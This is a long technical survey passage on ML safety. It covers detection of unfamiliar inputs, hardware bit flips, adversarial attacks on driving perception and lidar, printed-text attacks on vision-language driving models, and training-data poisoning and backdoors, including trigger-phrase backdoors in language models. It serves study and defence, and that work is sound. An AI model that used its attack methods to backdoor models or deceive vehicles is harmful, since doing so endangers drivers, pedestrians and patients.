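Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise inputs that differ from the training data, so that the system can slow down or hand over control. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe two ways a model can fail to learn part of its operating domain. The training data may contain too few examples of a rare traffic sign, or the model may fail to learn a sign that the data do contain. A detector that only compares inputs with the training data could easily miss the second problem.

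The simplest detector uses the classifier's own confidence. It raises an alarm when

1 − maxₖ p(k | x) > t

where k runs over the known labels and t is a threshold. More elaborate detectors look at the network's raw scores or internal activity. Researchers often compare them by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random unfamiliar input a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5.

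Jingyang Zhang, Jingkang Yang and colleagues (2023) compared many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs in *OpenOOD v1.5* and found that none was consistently best. With a network trained on ImageNet, one of the stronger methods scored about 0.96 on images very different from the training set, such as textures, but only about 0.78 on objects resembling the known categories. The second figure matters more for a self-driving car, which is more likely to encounter an unusual vehicle than an image of a texture.

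Even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of them, raises a false alarm on 5% of familiar inputs, and 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Among 100,000 inputs:

- 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95.
- 99,900 are familiar, and the detector raises 4,995 false alarms.

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or 1.9%. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.1%. At ten images a second, a 5% rate means 1,800 false alarms an hour. Waiting for several alarms in a row would help less than expected, because false alarms, like missed detections, tend to come in runs. The detector may still be useful if the response does little harm when the alarm is false, such as easing off the accelerator, but it raises too many false alarms to trigger emergency stops.

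### Bit flips and silent data corruption

A network can also produce wrong results because of a fault in the chip running it. Radiation, electrical noise or wear can turn a stored 0 into a 1, or make a processor miscalculate. Engineers call the wrong result silent data corruption if the program neither crashes nor reports an error. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, by Harish Dixit and colleagues at Facebook (2021), describes a faulty processor core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. Software that used the result as a file size treated the file as empty.

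To study such errors in a neural network, researchers inject faults, usually by flipping one bit in software, and compare the output with the original. The effect depends heavily on which bit is flipped. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale, and 23 fraction bits that hold its digits. If a network parameter is 0.5, flipping the last fraction bit changes it by about 0.00000006. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can overwhelm the other values in the calculation.

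Sanghyun Hong, Pietro Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, examined 19 image classifiers. In a typical one, 40–50% of the parameters had a bit that could lower accuracy by more than 10% if it flipped. It was usually the highest exponent bit, one of the parameter's 32 bits, so a flip at a random position would do that much damage roughly one time in 70. Storing parameters as 8-bit integers limits the harm, because a flip can change a value by at most half the range the format can represent.

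Error-correcting memory typically adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which lets it repair any single flipped bit and detect any two. It protects stored parameters well, but cannot detect when a processor calculates a wrong value and stores it correctly. Range checks can catch some of these errors. Engineers record the largest and smallest values that each layer produces on training data, then clip anything outside those limits. Zitao Chen, Guanpeng Li and Karthik Pattabiraman (2021), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, found that this made eight networks between 3 and 50 times as resilient to faults, with no loss of accuracy. A clipped value is still wrong, but the rest of the network can usually compensate for it. Range checks miss errors that stay within the normal range.

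A wrong output does not necessarily endanger anyone, because a car recalculates its plan many times a second. Saurabh Jha and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, injected faults into driving software from Nvidia and Baidu in simulation. Several weeks of random injection produced no dangerous outcome. A search that concentrated on moments when the car had little safety margin found 561 dangerous faults in under four hours. The search shows which faults the system needs protection against, but not how often they would cause a crash, because fault injection does not measure how often the chip suffers such faults in service or how often the car has so little safety margin.

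## Attack experiments on machine perception, from academic models to cars on sale

An attacker can search for an input that causes a dangerous error, whereas rain, dirt and flipped bits cause one only by chance. Researchers began running such searches on image classifiers more than a decade ago, and have since attacked lidar detectors, complete driving systems and the sign recognition in cars on sale.

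### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the parameters as they are and adjusts the input to make the loss large. For an image x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ that achieves

max ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for all i

The limit ε is the same as in the robustness proofs, but the attacker is looking for a counterexample.

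A white-box attacker can calculate the gradient, which shows how quickly the loss rises or falls as each pixel value changes. The simplest attack moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

Tiny changes to an image can add up to a large effect because, near that image, a network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose an image has 150,528 values, all with weights of the same size. If each value moves by ε in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out, and their total effect grows only with the square root of the number of values. If an attacker chooses the directions so that every change shifts the sum the same way, the effect grows with the number itself. The attacker's changes therefore have about √150,528, or 388, times the effect of typical random ones, so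 a network can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail under an attack too faint to see.

In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) drove an Audi Q8 through three junctions while several models predicted its path from 97 numbers describing its motion, its lane and nearby road users. Without an attack, the predicted end point was off by less than 0.08 metres. The researchers then changed each number by at most 0.05. Making the changes in a single step increased the error by between 1.8 and 2.9 metres, and making them in ten smaller steps increased it by up to about 8 metres. The predictions did not steer the car, and a real attacker would need access to the car's software to change these numbers.

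An image altered to mislead one network often misleads another trained for the same task, an effect called transfer. Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered small photographs so that a network would assign them to a randomly chosen category, then relabelled each photograph with that category. The new labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained only on these photographs classified 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the category in ordinary photographs, although people do not notice them. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, so one alteration can mislead several networks.

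Transfer makes black-box attacks practical, because an attacker can use a public model as a surrogate for the secret one.

### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the model while it learns. At each step, the training program searches for a damaging change to each example and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered version:

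min over θ of (1/n) Σ max ℓ(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ), with every δᵢ inside the limit

Researchers compare the results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 models. Its standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks, and a model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all of them. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports that two undefended face classifiers, each at least 95% accurate on ordinary images, got none of 1,024 images right under AutoAttack with a limit of about 8/255. Another network in the paper, modified to protect the privacy of its training data, classified 89% of images correctly under one of the four attacks but only 1% under another, so testing with the weaker attack alone would have made it seem robust.

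The most robust models on the leaderboard do much better, according to figures collected by Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*:

| Test images | Limit ε | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The newest of these models dates from 2024, so researchers may be able to do better now. But these figures measure the models only against known attacks, and a better attack would lower them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), eleven other ImageNet models from the leaderboard scored 2 to 6 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under a single 100-step attack. A better attack cannot lower a certified accuracy, but the certified figure for CIFAR-10 at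 the same limit was only 35.5%.

Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel found that the 30 ImageNet models on the leaderboard were, on average, 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design. Their accuracy under attack averaged 46.7%, while an undefended network's would be close to zero. Given those averages, adversarial training reduces total errors only if attackers alter more than about 15% of the images. This calculation weights all errors equally, but an attacker can choose the image where an error does the most harm.

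The protection is also specific to the kind of change used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that ten RobustBench models lost 23.5 points on average when the tests included changes measured in other ways. This is a serious limitation for cars, because a sticker on a road sign changes a small part of the image a lot rather than every pixel slightly.

### Signs, road markings and light

A physical attack has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light as the car approaches. Attackers therefore search for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) credits Eykholt and colleagues with the first such study of traffic signs, in which printed black-and-white stickers misled the recognition system. Later attacks mostly hide a real sign or make the system detect a sign that is not there.

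False signs are more flexible, since the attacker does not have to touch any real sign. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but like a particular traffic sign to a detector. An attacker could put one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. The pictures succeeded 83.3% of the time on average in physical tests at different distances, angles and light levels, and 97% of the time against the sign recognition in two production cars. An earlier method based on image generation succeeded only 15.3% of the time. Its pictures were also poorly disguised, since 68% of participants in a user study took them for real signs.

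Attackers can also use light. Takami Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, disrupted sign recognition with reflected infrared laser light, which people cannot see but some cameras record. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, projected false lane lines onto the track in front of small research cars, which then steered far off their normal course. The cars' software still ran at its usual speed, so a monitor that checked only for computing problems would have missed the attack. The cars travelled at one to two metres per second, relied on a single camera and had no defences. A full-size car with more sensors might respond differently.

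### Lidar and sensor fusion

A lidar sensor sends out a laser pulse and calculates the distance to an object as d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo returns. It has no simple way to tell whether a returning pulse is a real echo. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) describes the usual way to deceive the sensor, in which an attacker's device records its pulses and sends back delayed copies. An extra delay of 100 nanoseconds makes a point appear 15 metres further away.

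*ATLAS* (2026), a collection of simulated lidar attacks, assumes an attacker at the roadside. Earlier experiments showed that such an attacker can add thousands of false points to each lidar frame, enough to form the shape of an object. The attacker needs to know the sensor's scan pattern, which is public, but nothing about the detection model. Interference can also remove real points. Researchers generally consider removing points more dangerous than adding them, because a car that fails to detect an obstacle may drive into it. Removing points could also defeat a lidar-based guard, because the guard's proof holds only if the sensor works.

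According to *SoK* (2025), a review of how sensor attacks affect the whole vehicle, hiding an object from a car's lidar leads to a collision when three conditions are met: the car relies mainly on lidar when combining its sensor data, the attack is nearly continuous, and it takes effect at close range.

Combining several sensors, known as sensor fusion, should make a car harder to deceive, but the benefit depends on how the car combines them. Suppose an attack on the camera and an attack on the lidar each work 30% of the time, independently. If the car reports an obstacle whenever either sensor detects one, an attacker who tries both can create a false obstacle 51% of the time but can hide a real one only 9% of the time. If the car requires both sensors to agree, the two figures swap. Real systems weigh the evidence in more complicated ways, but making it harder to hide an object still tends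 to make it easier to fake one.

An attacker can also coordinate the two attacks. In *SoK*, a separate review of 48 attack studies, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) describe physical objects designed to deceive camera, lidar and radar together, and false lidar points that are consistent with what the camera detects. They also simulated their own attack, which combined an infrared laser with lidar interference and created false objects that the fused system accepted with high confidence. A coordinated attack can therefore disable two safeguards at once, as dust can in the robot cell. But few of the 48 studies attacked fusion, and the new attack was tested only in simulation, which is easier than aiming at two sensors on a moving car.

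### Driving software that reads

Some newer vehicles and robots use vision-language models, which process images and text together. These models can read writing in a scene, and the writing can change what they do. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Gabriel Goh and colleagues (2021), showed that the model CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label as an iPod. In *CHAI* (2025), Luis Burbano and colleagues placed printed commands in view of models controlling vehicles and drones, and the models sometimes followed them. These attacks work because the models can't reliably distinguish their operator's instructions from text that their cameras pick up.

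Pictures can also steer these models. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker's car that drives in front of the victim's car with a screen on its back. A rear-facing camera records how the victim's car responds, and software chooses the next picture from a prepared set. If the car does not turn sharply enough, for instance, the screen shows a picture that induces a stronger turn. On 34 of 39 routes, the victim's car drove to the attacker's destination instead of its own. The attack also worked well on two different driving programs, one of them SimLingo, which uses a vision-language model.

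The attack is designed for a car that drives mainly by camera. The pictures make the car leave its planned route, so a runtime monitor could detect the attack by comparing the car's position with that route, without using the camera.

### Four cars on sale

Researchers developed most of the attacks above on academic models, whose parameters are public. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published sign-hiding attacks would work on four car models on sale in the United States. They name five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but do not reveal which four they tested.

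Wang and colleagues chose the three attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests. They rebuilt the attacks because none of the original teams had released their code, and their versions worked about as well as the originals, or better, on the original surrogate models. They built each attack on two surrogates. Of the four cars, one recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both, which made five functions to attack and 30 combinations of attack, surrogate and function. The team printed the patterns, put them on signs in an empty rooftop car park, and drove each car past at 5 miles an hour, three times for each combination.

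Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run, and the other two worked in all three runs. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, the one that recognised both kinds of sign, but neither hid a speed-limit sign from it. The original papers reported an average transfer success of 51.6%, but their figures did not predict which attacks would work. The attack with a published rate of 89.8% failed on every car, while one of the two successes came from an attack with a published rate of 18.9%.

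With only three runs, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, by the formula behind the 3/p rule, and one that succeeded every time could have a rate as low as 37%. The 28 failures are more convincing together, since they amount to 84 unsuccessful runs. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023, but they count every car the five brands sold after testing only one model from each of four.

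The comparison with 51.6% is also inexact because the studies measured success differently. The original papers mostly counted the share of individual images in which an attack worked, while Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

### Signs that stay in memory

Wang and colleagues attributed the difference between results for single images and for a whole approach to the way cars store detected signs. They showed each stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign in every run. Ordinary tracking software keeps a detection for at most three seconds, but these three cars stored the sign and its location until they had passed that location.

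An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while a false sign has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability x at each of m independent moments, its overall chance of success is xᵐ for hiding a sign and 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ for creating a false one. With 20 moments, an attack that hides a sign 90% of the time at each moment has an overall chance of 0.9²⁰, or 12%. A false sign that works 10% of the time at each moment has an overall chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

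| Moments when the car could detect the sign | Hiding a sign, 90% success at each | False sign, 10% success at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

Wang and colleagues consider two to five chances to store a sign realistic at normal speeds, if a car needs one second to store it. Their own test was closer to twenty chances, because a car travelling at 5 miles an hour takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. The low speed may therefore have made the signs harder to hide than they would be on an ordinary street. However, one second was the shortest storage time they tested, and a car that can store a sign faster has more chances at any speed.

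Assuming independence exaggerates the contrast, because a pattern that hides a sign at one moment will probably hide it at the next. If all 20 moments succeeded or failed together, the overall chances would be 90% for hiding and 10% for the false sign. The true values should lie between these and the table's 12% and 88%.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of the formula to outdoor measurements on six academic detectors. One of the three attacks hid a stop sign in 39% of images, and a false-sign attack by the same team worked in a smaller share. With storage taken into account, the hiding attack succeeded 12% of the time and the false-sign attack 64%. Ma and colleagues later achieved a 97% success rate with false signs on two production cars, which fits this pattern, though the two studies share two researchers.

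Sign storage cannot explain all the results from the four cars. One car did not store signs yet resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the car that two attacks deceived did store them. Many of the attacks probably failed simply because patterns built on public models did not transfer to the manufacturers' own models.

### From a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre

Researchers disagree about how much an attack on a component reveals about the danger to the whole vehicle. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier results on both sides. In one, an attack made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time without changing the complete driving system's behaviour. In another, patches on the road surface made a lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted.

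The most informative experiments are closed-loop tests, in which the component's output moves the vehicle and so changes what its sensors record next. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) ran one in a driving simulator, with SimLingo controlling the car. They altered a picture of a red flower so that a surrogate detector would classify it as a stop sign, and put it on pedestrians' T-shirts at a junction where they had removed the real sign.

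When one stationary pedestrian wore the altered picture, SimLingo reported a stop sign about 18 times per run, compared with 10 for a pedestrian in plain clothes. However, the car never came to a full stop for a stop sign in ten runs, nor did it when the pedestrian walked. The researchers then gave each of two pedestrians half the picture. The car never stopped when the pair stood still, but it stopped in five of ten runs when they walked alongside it. Their movement kept the picture in view for longer, so the car slowed gradually before it reached the junction.

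The alteration may have mattered less than the movement. Two walking pedestrians with the original flower picture stopped the car in three runs out of ten, and two in plain clothes stopped it once. With so few runs, the difference between five stops and three could easily be chance. The choice of software also favoured the attack, since SimLingo was the only one of 27 driving programs that reliably stopped at stop signs.

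Ma and colleagues found that component and system results matched more closely. In their simulations, the disguised signs caused a needless emergency stop every time, while earlier false-sign attacks never did. The rear-screen attack by Sun and colleagues controlled where the car drove.

These results conflict less than they appear to, partly because a driving system combines detections over time. A brief error may have no effect, but one that lasts, or that the attacker keeps renewing, can change the car's path. The type of error also matters, since a false stop sign only has to trigger the car's normal response, while an obstacle has to stay hidden until it is too late to brake. Judging an attack's effect on the car therefore requires its per-image success rate against a component, how long the errors last and how the car uses each detection.

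Much of that information is missing for cars on sale. Wang and colleagues recorded whether a sign appeared on the display, not whether the car braked, and the closed-loop tests used simulators and research software. A manufacturer could run the same attacks on its complete system on a closed track, but outside researchers usually have to infer from the dashboard what the software is doing.

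## Training data: experiments with poisoned and mislabelled examples

An attacker who alters the training data changes the model itself, whereas a sticker on a road sign changes only the model's input. The effect lasts until engineers notice it and retrain the model. Careless labelling can have the same result.

### Where bad data can enter

Suppose a hospital group builds a model to find pneumonia on chest X-rays. Technicians take the images, and radiologists or a text-reading program label them. Engineers add images from a public collection and use the whole set to adapt a pretrained model from a vendor. Every few months they retrain it on new patients.

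Errors or tampering can enter at every step. For vehicles, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes attackers who intercept the data during collection. Writing about hospitals, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, 2026) are most concerned about technicians, record keepers and analysts, whose jobs already let them add data. They also consider a corrupt partner hospital, and a vendor whose poisoned model reaches 50 to 200 institutions. These scenarios are hypothetical, as are the estimates that such attacks would typically go unnoticed for 6 to 12 months or longer.

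Many public datasets are also vulnerable because they are only lists of web addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that some of the listed domains had expired and were for sale. For $60, they could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets.

### How poisoning changes a model

Suppose a factory model measures the width of the widest dark line on a part and rejects the part if that width exceeds a cutoff. Training sets the cutoff halfway between the average width for good parts and the average for cracked ones. With 100 good parts averaging 2 and 100 cracked parts averaging 8, the cutoff is 5.

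Some poisoning lowers overall accuracy. If someone relabels 20 typical cracked parts as good, the average for parts labelled good rises to 3 and the cutoff rises from 5 to 5.5, so parts with cracks between 5 and 5.5 now pass. A test on correctly labelled parts can reveal this.

Targeted poisoning affects only particular cases. For example, a more complex model might also use the position of a crack. If an attacker relabels only the cracks beside a bolt hole as sound, the model learns to accept cracks there. If such cracks occur in 1% of parts, overall accuracy falls by no more than one percentage point.

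A backdoor depends on a trigger, such as a dot of blue paint. Suppose the model rejects a part when

w − 5 − v·d > 0

where d is 1 if the part has a dot and 0 if it does not, and v is a parameter. The attacker adds cracked parts with dots to the training set and labels them "good". Training fits these examples by making v large, say 10. A part with a crack of 8 and a dot then scores 8 − 5 − 10 = −7, and passes. Without a dot, v drops out of the formula, so a test set of undotted parts gives the same accuracy as before. Real networks have no separate parameter for the trigger, so their ordinary accuracy may change slightly.

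### Backdoors in medical images, driving and factory inspection

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared relabelling with backdoors on small images of digits and clothing. Relabelling noticeably lowered accuracy. The backdoors worked on at least 96.7% of images containing the trigger, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

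Medical images gave similar results. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, put a small white square in the corner of 1% of a set of 4,708 chest X-rays, or about 47 images, and changed their labels. The attacker in this experiment could alter data but not the training program. The square then changed the diagnosis 98.9% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary X-rays was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% without poisoning, so testing on them would not have revealed the attack. But the images were only 28 by 28 pixels, and the attacker also has to get the square onto a patient's scan, where someone with that access might simply falsify the scan instead.

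An attacker may not need the training data. A hospital can adapt a large medical model by adding a prompt, here a small set of learned numbers, to its text input while leaving the model's own parameters fixed. An earlier attack, BAPLe, trained a prompt together with a faint noise pattern. The model then gave the attacker's chosen label to over 90% of images with the pattern and remained accurate on other images. An attacker could post such a prompt in a public repository. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) moved infected prompts between four medical models and found that the backdoor could carry over, though unevenly. They also trained replacement prompts on a few clean, labelled images, pushing each prompt away from the infected original. This weakened the backdoor more consistently than blurring or compressing the images did.

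*BadDreamer* (2026) used an ordinary sight, a delivery rider in a yellow helmet, as the trigger for an attack on a driving system that predicts how a scene will develop and plans accordingly. It altered 2.5% or 5% of the fine-tuning examples so that the system learned to leave the rider out of its predictions. The attack changed the car's planned action 86.2% of the time when the rider was in view, while the system's ordinary prediction error stayed about the same. A similar rider in blue also triggered the attack 24.6% of the time, and a yellow bicycle 31.4%, so a road test with enough ordinary riders might expose it.

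There is less evidence on factories. Inspection models often learn what good products look like and flag anything too different. *BadSAD* (2024) describes a backdoor that makes a defective item with a trigger look close to normal, but it assumes an attacker with complete control of training, which a dishonest parts supplier would not have. A more ordinary danger is that defective items, or signs of an earlier fault, get into the "normal" training data. For industrial control systems, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied detectors that keep learning in service and have paid less attention to contamination of the original training set.

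### The number or the share of poisoned examples

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make models with huge training sets hard to poison. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase.

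With 250 poisoned documents in the training text, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the text. The same was true when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. Further training on clean text weakened one of the backdoors. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted during pretraining survive the safety training that normally follows.

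Abtahi and colleagues conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI regardless of dataset size. This goes further than the evidence. Souly and colleagues studied only language models and fairly simple behaviours. Tamang's backdoor worked with about 47 X-rays. But *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025), which used patterns of movement by nearby vehicles as triggers, tested poisoning rates of 10% to 40% and found that more complex patterns needed higher rates.

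Poisoned training data can make a model produce medical misinformation without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a large public collection of training text. According to NYU Langone, where the team's senior researcher works, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with AI-written falsehoods significantly increased the risk of medical harm. Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. An attacker can poison the data without access to the developer's computers by putting false text on web pages that a crawler will collect, and can hide the text in a page's code where human readers will not see it.

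The share of training data that is poisoned may matter more for this attack than for a backdoor, because the data also contains correct statements about the drug that contradict the false ones, but nothing that contradicts an invented trigger phrase. Neither study tested this explanation.

### Hospitals that train jointly

Hospitals that cannot share patient images can use federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own images and sends the updated parameters to a server, which averages them. Outsiders cannot check a hospital's images because they never see them.

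Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, studied a network that converts MRI scans into synthetic CT scans for planning radiotherapy. Four centres with 79 patients trained it together. The researchers mixed noise into one centre's images and measured the average error at a fifth centre in Hounsfield units, the CT density scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. These are the results when they corrupted the centre with the most patients:

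| Noise in that centre's images | Error with averaging | Error with the median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 109 |
| 10% | 121 | 109 |
| 50% | 207 | 114 |
| 100% | 787 | 131 |

The last column shows a defence called robust aggregation, in which the server takes the median of each parameter instead of the mean. Suppose three honest centres send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for some parameter and the corrupt one sends 50. The mean is 13.25, but the median is 1.05.

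The median is less useful against small changes. With 10% noise in a different centre's images, averaging did slightly better than the median (104 against 108), probably because the noise resembles the normal differences between scanners. Raggio and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this resemblance, and that routine checks for plausible anatomy may miss small density errors that affect the radiation dose. The attacker in their experiments added only random noise, and one who designed each update to stay within the normal range would be harder to stop.

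Joint training is also vulnerable to backdoors and targeted attacks. *Secure yet fragile* reports backdoors that worked on up to 100% of triggered medical images under plain averaging. In *Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances*, an attack reduced accuracy on one type of grid disturbance to nearly zero. A median-based defence raised it to about 93% when 10% to 40% of participants were malicious, but no median can help once attackers are the majority.

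Privacy protection can interfere with this defence. Raggio and colleagues also tested secure aggregation, which encrypts the updates so that the server can recover only their sum. This prevented the server from identifying whose scans a centre had used. They call the two defences complementary, but they tested them separately, and a server cannot calculate a median from the sum alone.

### Honest label errors

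Labels contain many mistakes even when nobody has tampered with them. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had people search for pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used collection of driving images. At least 11 people then judged each one. At least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and the new labels included many small figures. In medicine, *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists make errors in 3–5% of their daily work and disagree with each other nearly 25% of the time on some tasks.

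Random labelling mistakes do less harm than these rates suggest, because they cancel out. *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (David Rolnick and colleagues, 2017) reports that a digit classifier was still more than 90% accurate after training on 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. Systematic mistakes do not cancel out, so if annotators regularly overlook distant pedestrians, a detector learns to treat them as background, much as it would after targeted poisoning. If the same annotators labelled the test images, the test will count a correct detection of a distant pedestrian as a false alarm.

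Wrong test labels can make a good model look bad. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) studied this for diagnostic models whose test labels came from a language model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the language model labels all of them correctly but also labels 5% of the 900 healthy patients, 45 people, as ill. A diagnostic model that detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people will flag 90 of the ill patients and about 2 of the 45. Its measured sensitivity is 92 out of 145, or 63%, instead of the true 90%.

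The error can also make a model look better than it is. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that models can learn to copy the mistakes in their training labels. If the diagnostic model was trained on labels from the same program and also flags all 45 healthy patients, its measured sensitivity rises to 135 out of 145, or 93%.

Software can find some labelling errors by comparing the labels with a detector's predictions. Penquitt and colleagues found hundreds of errors this way with much less work than labelling from scratch, but even the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors.

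Honest labelling errors can also hide an attack. In a set where 1% of labels are poisoned and 4% are honest mistakes, an auditor has to recheck 299 random images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. The auditor would also find about 12 honest mistakes, and might assume the poisoned labels were mistakes too. Rechecking labels does not help against a clean-label attack, in which the attacker alters the images but leaves their labels correct.

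### Provenance records and outlier screening

A provenance record lists where each item came from and who has changed it. Engineers can add a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, which will no longer match if anyone alters the file. A hash check would catch an attacker who buys an expired domain and swaps the pictures, although it also rejects pictures that a website has merely resized. The check does not protect against a technician who enters a false label in the first place. If someone later discovers the fraud, however, engineers can use the record to find and remove the technician's other items, then retrain the model.

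Outlier screening looks for poisoned examples in the data themselves. Tamang tested a method that takes all the images with a given label, splits them into two groups according to the network's internal activity, and flags the smaller group if it contains no more than 35% of the images. On the X-rays, it caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned images on average at every poisoning rate, and raised no false alarms on clean data. On the ten categories of photographs in CIFAR-10, the results were less reliable:

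| Share of photographs poisoned | Backdoor success | Poisoned photographs caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| 5% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| 10% | 97.2% | 0% |

With no poisoning, the method falsely flagged 3.0% and 3.5% of the photographs in two of five training runs, and none in the other three. Tamang could not explain the difference.

The 35% limit probably explains why the method caught nothing at 10% poisoning. If a category makes up a share q of the data and the attacker adds poisoned examples equal to a share p, the poisoned fraction of that category is p/(q + p). With q = 10%, this fraction is 33% when p is 5%, just under the limit, and 50% when p is 10%. An attacker who knew the limit could therefore aim to poison about 5.4% of the data. With 1,000 equal categories instead of ten, 0.054% would be enough. At 10% poisoning, a second screening method, which has no such limit, also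 did little better than guessing, for unknown reasons.

Attackers can also design poisoned examples to evade screening. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Xiangyu Qi, Tinghao Xie and colleagues (2023) created poisoned images whose representations inside the network mixed with those of clean images, and screening methods that rely on separating the two largely failed. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences in *SoK*. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, and almost none had been tested against an attacker who knew how the defence worked. When the reviewers retested selected defences on harder images and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse.

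### Checking the output

Another option is to accept that some bad data will get through and check the model's outputs. Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing models from different vendors, or older versions of the same model, and sending disagreements to clinicians. They have not validated the idea, and models trained on the same poisoned data may well agree on wrong outputs.

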